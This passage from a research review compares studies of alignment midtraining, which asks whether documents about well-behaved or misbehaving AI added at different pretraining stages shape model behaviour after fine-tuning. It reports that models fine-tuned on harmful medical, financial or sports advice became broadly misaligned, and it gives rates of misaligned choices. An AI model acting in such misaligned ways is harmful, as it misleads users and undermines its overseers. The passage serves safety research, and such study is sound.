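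Two more tests by Tice and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions unrelated to good behaviour. Misalignment stayed near the level it had reached after fine-tuning, and the models showed no sign of the return to pretrained behaviour that elasticity predicts. They also fine-tuned the models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. All four models became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text consistently protected them.

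### Text about misbehaving AI

The last row of the table fits poorly with the idea that first-learned behaviour persists. If it did, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AI should have ended up worse than the baseline, but it ended up better, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in later training. For example, a model that has learned to represent deception clearly might need only a small adjustment to avoid it.

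Their experiments on timing complicate this explanation. They added the same kinds of documents either only during midtraining or only in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before and after fine-tuning, which fell from 45% to 34% for the baseline.

| When the documents were added | Tokens added | Well-behaved AI | Misbehaving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% → 9% | 51% → 21% |
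| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% → 14% | 67% → 42% |
| Extra final stage | 0.5 billion | 1% → 9% | 74% → 43% |

Documents about misbehaving AI helped only when they appeared throughout training. When they were added late, the model was worse than the baseline even after fine-tuning. The exposure may have to come early, or it may take 5.5 billion tokens. Part of this odd result also began before fine-tuning. The model that had these documents throughout became much less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although their share of the text had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

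Introducing documents about well-behaved AI early in pretraining brought little visible benefit. Adding them in an extra final stage produced the same 9% with an eleventh of the text. The late documents lost some of their effect during fine-tuning, while those spread throughout pretraining lost almost none. Either early learning or the elevenfold difference in the amount of text would produce that pattern.

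The two late versions used equal amounts of artificial documents, so comparing them separates timing from amount. The later version did better with good documents and about the same with bad ones. However, artificial documents made up half of the text in the final stage and only 1% in midtraining, so concentration changed along with timing.

Sam and colleagues also found that introducing safety data earlier was not always better. Their data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the harm, and examples of refusals. Under ordinary text generation, models were often safest when this data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining, both before and after instruction training. These models were trained on less safety data than the model that had it from the start, so the amount can't explain their advantage. When a special search dropped draft answers likely to be harmful, starting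 at the beginning worked best. The models that started later were first trained on text without harmful material, so their early data also differed in content.

### Document format and realistic tests

Tice and colleagues also tried two collections of stories with admirable AI characters, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. The stories reduced misalignment much less than the documents about high-stakes choices. Much of their text was plot and scenery, and they resembled the test questions less. If the weaker resemblance explains the smaller effect, the good behaviour may depend on situations being similar to those in the training documents.

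The main test used new situations but kept the two-choice format that the models had practised in midtraining and again in fine-tuning. It therefore shows that the lesson carried over to new situations, but not whether it would carry over to long conversations or work with tools. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, summarise less encouraging results from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to the work on misaligned documents. The effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models learned to reason, and midtraining brought no clear improvement in realistic chat and agent tests.

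### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents with question-and-answer pairs as ways of teaching a value. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that could already follow instructions. They trained one copy on about 2,500 reports and policy papers that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

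The test had 26 questions about animal welfare. A separate model scored the answers on up to 13 criteria, such as whether they offered less harmful alternatives. The table shows the average scores.

| Training on animals | No later training | 2,500 ordinary examples | 5,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 76.8% | 47.9% | 52.2% |
| Questions and answers | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

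The document model scored much higher than the other model at first, slightly higher after 2,500 ordinary examples (p = 0.001), and not significantly higher after 5,000. Most of the gap closed during the first 2,500 examples because the document model's score fell. Both scores then rose, and the other model caught up. Since the ordinary examples had nothing to do with animals, the scores probably depend on general skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

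The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of document format, because the document model was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other model on 0.19 million, a 27-fold difference. Neither model learned compassion first, either, because both had already been through pretraining and instruction training.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order may explain why their effect faded while the one Tice and colleagues found lasted. But in a related experiment they started with a Llama model that had only been pretrained, and ordinary fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion score. The number of relevant tokens is at least as plausible an explanation, since even the shortest intervention by Tice and colleagues used about 100 times as many.

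Although the documents never mentioned people, models trained on them showed more compassion towards people than models trained on documents about urban density. The difference remained after ordinary instruction training (p = 0.009). The experiment didn't include models trained on the same material at a different stage, so it can't show whether timing contributed.

### When fine-tuning contradicts midtraining

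Baines and colleagues tested two conflicting lessons in an invented world, where pretraining should have little influence. The model played a clerk who assigned crews to trading voyages. It could follow a charter by sharing the work fairly among qualified crews, or it could choose the cheapest crew.

The largest model, with 110 billion weights, first trained on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one of these two motives, and then had general instruction training. It was then fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. In the test, the fair crew was no longer the cheapest. Models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and models trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

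The fine-tuning examples were identical, so the earlier documents must have determined what the models learned from those examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result, in which two models with the same fine-tuning adopted different values because they had trained on different documents beforehand.

This influence was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Models that had learned the charter first then followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. Models that had learned profit first chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. The second lesson therefore had a strong effect in both orders, even though the first had used far more text.

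This is consistent with the renewal analogy, because the test used the same kind of assignment as fine-tuning and the analogy predicts that the first lesson will return only in other contexts.

One result looks a little like that. In ordinary chat, the charter models trained on the conflicting assignments could still state the rules, and they expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as the models without that training. But the conflicting examples had taught them only which crew to choose, not what to say about the charter, so the chat questions did not bring the two lessons into conflict. A better test would give the models a new kind of decision where both motives apply, such as assigning builders to repair bridges.

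Early documents also gave only limited help with rules that fine-tuning left out. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but never required two of its seven clauses. The largest model followed those two clauses 53% of the time after training on charter documents and 19% of the time without them. For a model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

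### The same data, moved earlier

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating the effect of timing from the effect of amount. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, and also trained them on text about music. Each model went through the music text exactly once, partly during pretraining and partly in a separate stage afterwards. Only the split varied between models. They then trained all the models on chemistry.

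Moving more of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at predicting such text just after the music stage, but better at predicting it after the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues conclude that models retain the most when each stage includes some of the music text. The total amount was the same in every case, so early exposure seems to help models retain what they learn for longer.

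They explain this with a simplified network whose output is its input multiplied by two layers of weights. The network can use shared features, which matter for every subject, and specialised features, which matter only for music. It learns strong features first and may never learn weak ones. If a specialised feature has strength *β* in the music text, and music makes up a fraction *α* of pretraining, then

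effective strength in pretraining = *α* × *β*

When this exceeds a threshold, the network learns the specialised feature. Otherwise, the feature's weights stay at zero in both layers. The music stage cannot create the feature, because the gradient for each layer's weight is multiplied by the other layer's weight, which is also zero. The network then has to learn music by changing its shared features, which chemistry training later overwrites. Chemistry training doesn't change specialised features, because chemistry text never activates them.

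On this account, early learning lasts because it has its own features, and learning something first is only one way to give it those features. Moving the music text into pretraining also mixes it with other subjects, which could by itself help the learning last. Researchers could check this by placing all the music text in one block near the start of pretraining. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted music text after more training, and the music and chemistry lessons did not conflict. It therefore shows that early learning can last, but not whether it carries over to new contexts or survives later training that conflicts with it.

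### Early data that hinders later learning

Early training can also leave a lasting effect without preserving the behaviour it taught. Harwani and Zheng measure how much one dataset hinders the learning of another, which they call the target:

primacy sensitivity = final error when the other dataset came first − final error when the target came first

In small image-recognition networks, the other dataset consisted of real pictures with random labels. All the networks then trained mostly on correct labels. Narrow networks that had started with random labels remained worse at the real task, while wide networks recovered almost completely. The narrow networks reused more of the units that had been most active for the random labels. Wide networks may recover because they have spare units.

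By the end, the networks had largely forgotten the random labels, but having learned them still hindered the narrow networks, so this lasting effect is not renewal.

In Harwani and Zheng's language models, starting with another dataset remained a disadvantage at every size. But they gave larger models more training data, so these models did not gain spare capacity the way the wide image networks did. The results don't show whether the effect would disappear in a much larger model.

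Unequal amounts of data are again a problem, because English made up 87.5% of the training steps for models that began with it and 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng reduced the disadvantage by replacing 30% of all training steps with a sample of the later English text, a method they call "exposure therapy", which is unrelated to the treatment for phobias. This raised the share of English to about 56%, so the improvement could come from seeing English earlier or from seeing more of it.

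### How close the studies come to an order swap

None of these studies runs a full order swap like the one proposed for the invented word "velmar", but some include parts of it.

| Study | Conflicting lessons in both orders | Equal amounts | Formats swapped | Test beyond the training context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | No | Only for the two late stages | No | New situations, familiar format |
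| Sam and colleagues | No | No | No | Adversarial prompts |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | No | No | No | New subject |
| Baines and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Chat questions about the charter |
| Feng and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harwani and Zheng | Both orders, but no conflict | No | No | No |

The experiment by Baines and colleagues is the most useful starting point, because it teaches two conflicting motives in an invented world. The first lesson always came as documents and the second mostly as worked assignments. To complete the swap, they could teach both motives through equal numbers of assignments, with one set written as letters and the other as database records, and cover every combination of order and format. They would then test the model in a third format.

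The two sets would also need to be equally varied, since a lesson with more varied examples may carry over better for that reason alone. Matching the conditions can change the result. In Nelson's work with rats, he could no longer detect the expected effect of order once both orders involved an equally ambiguous tone.
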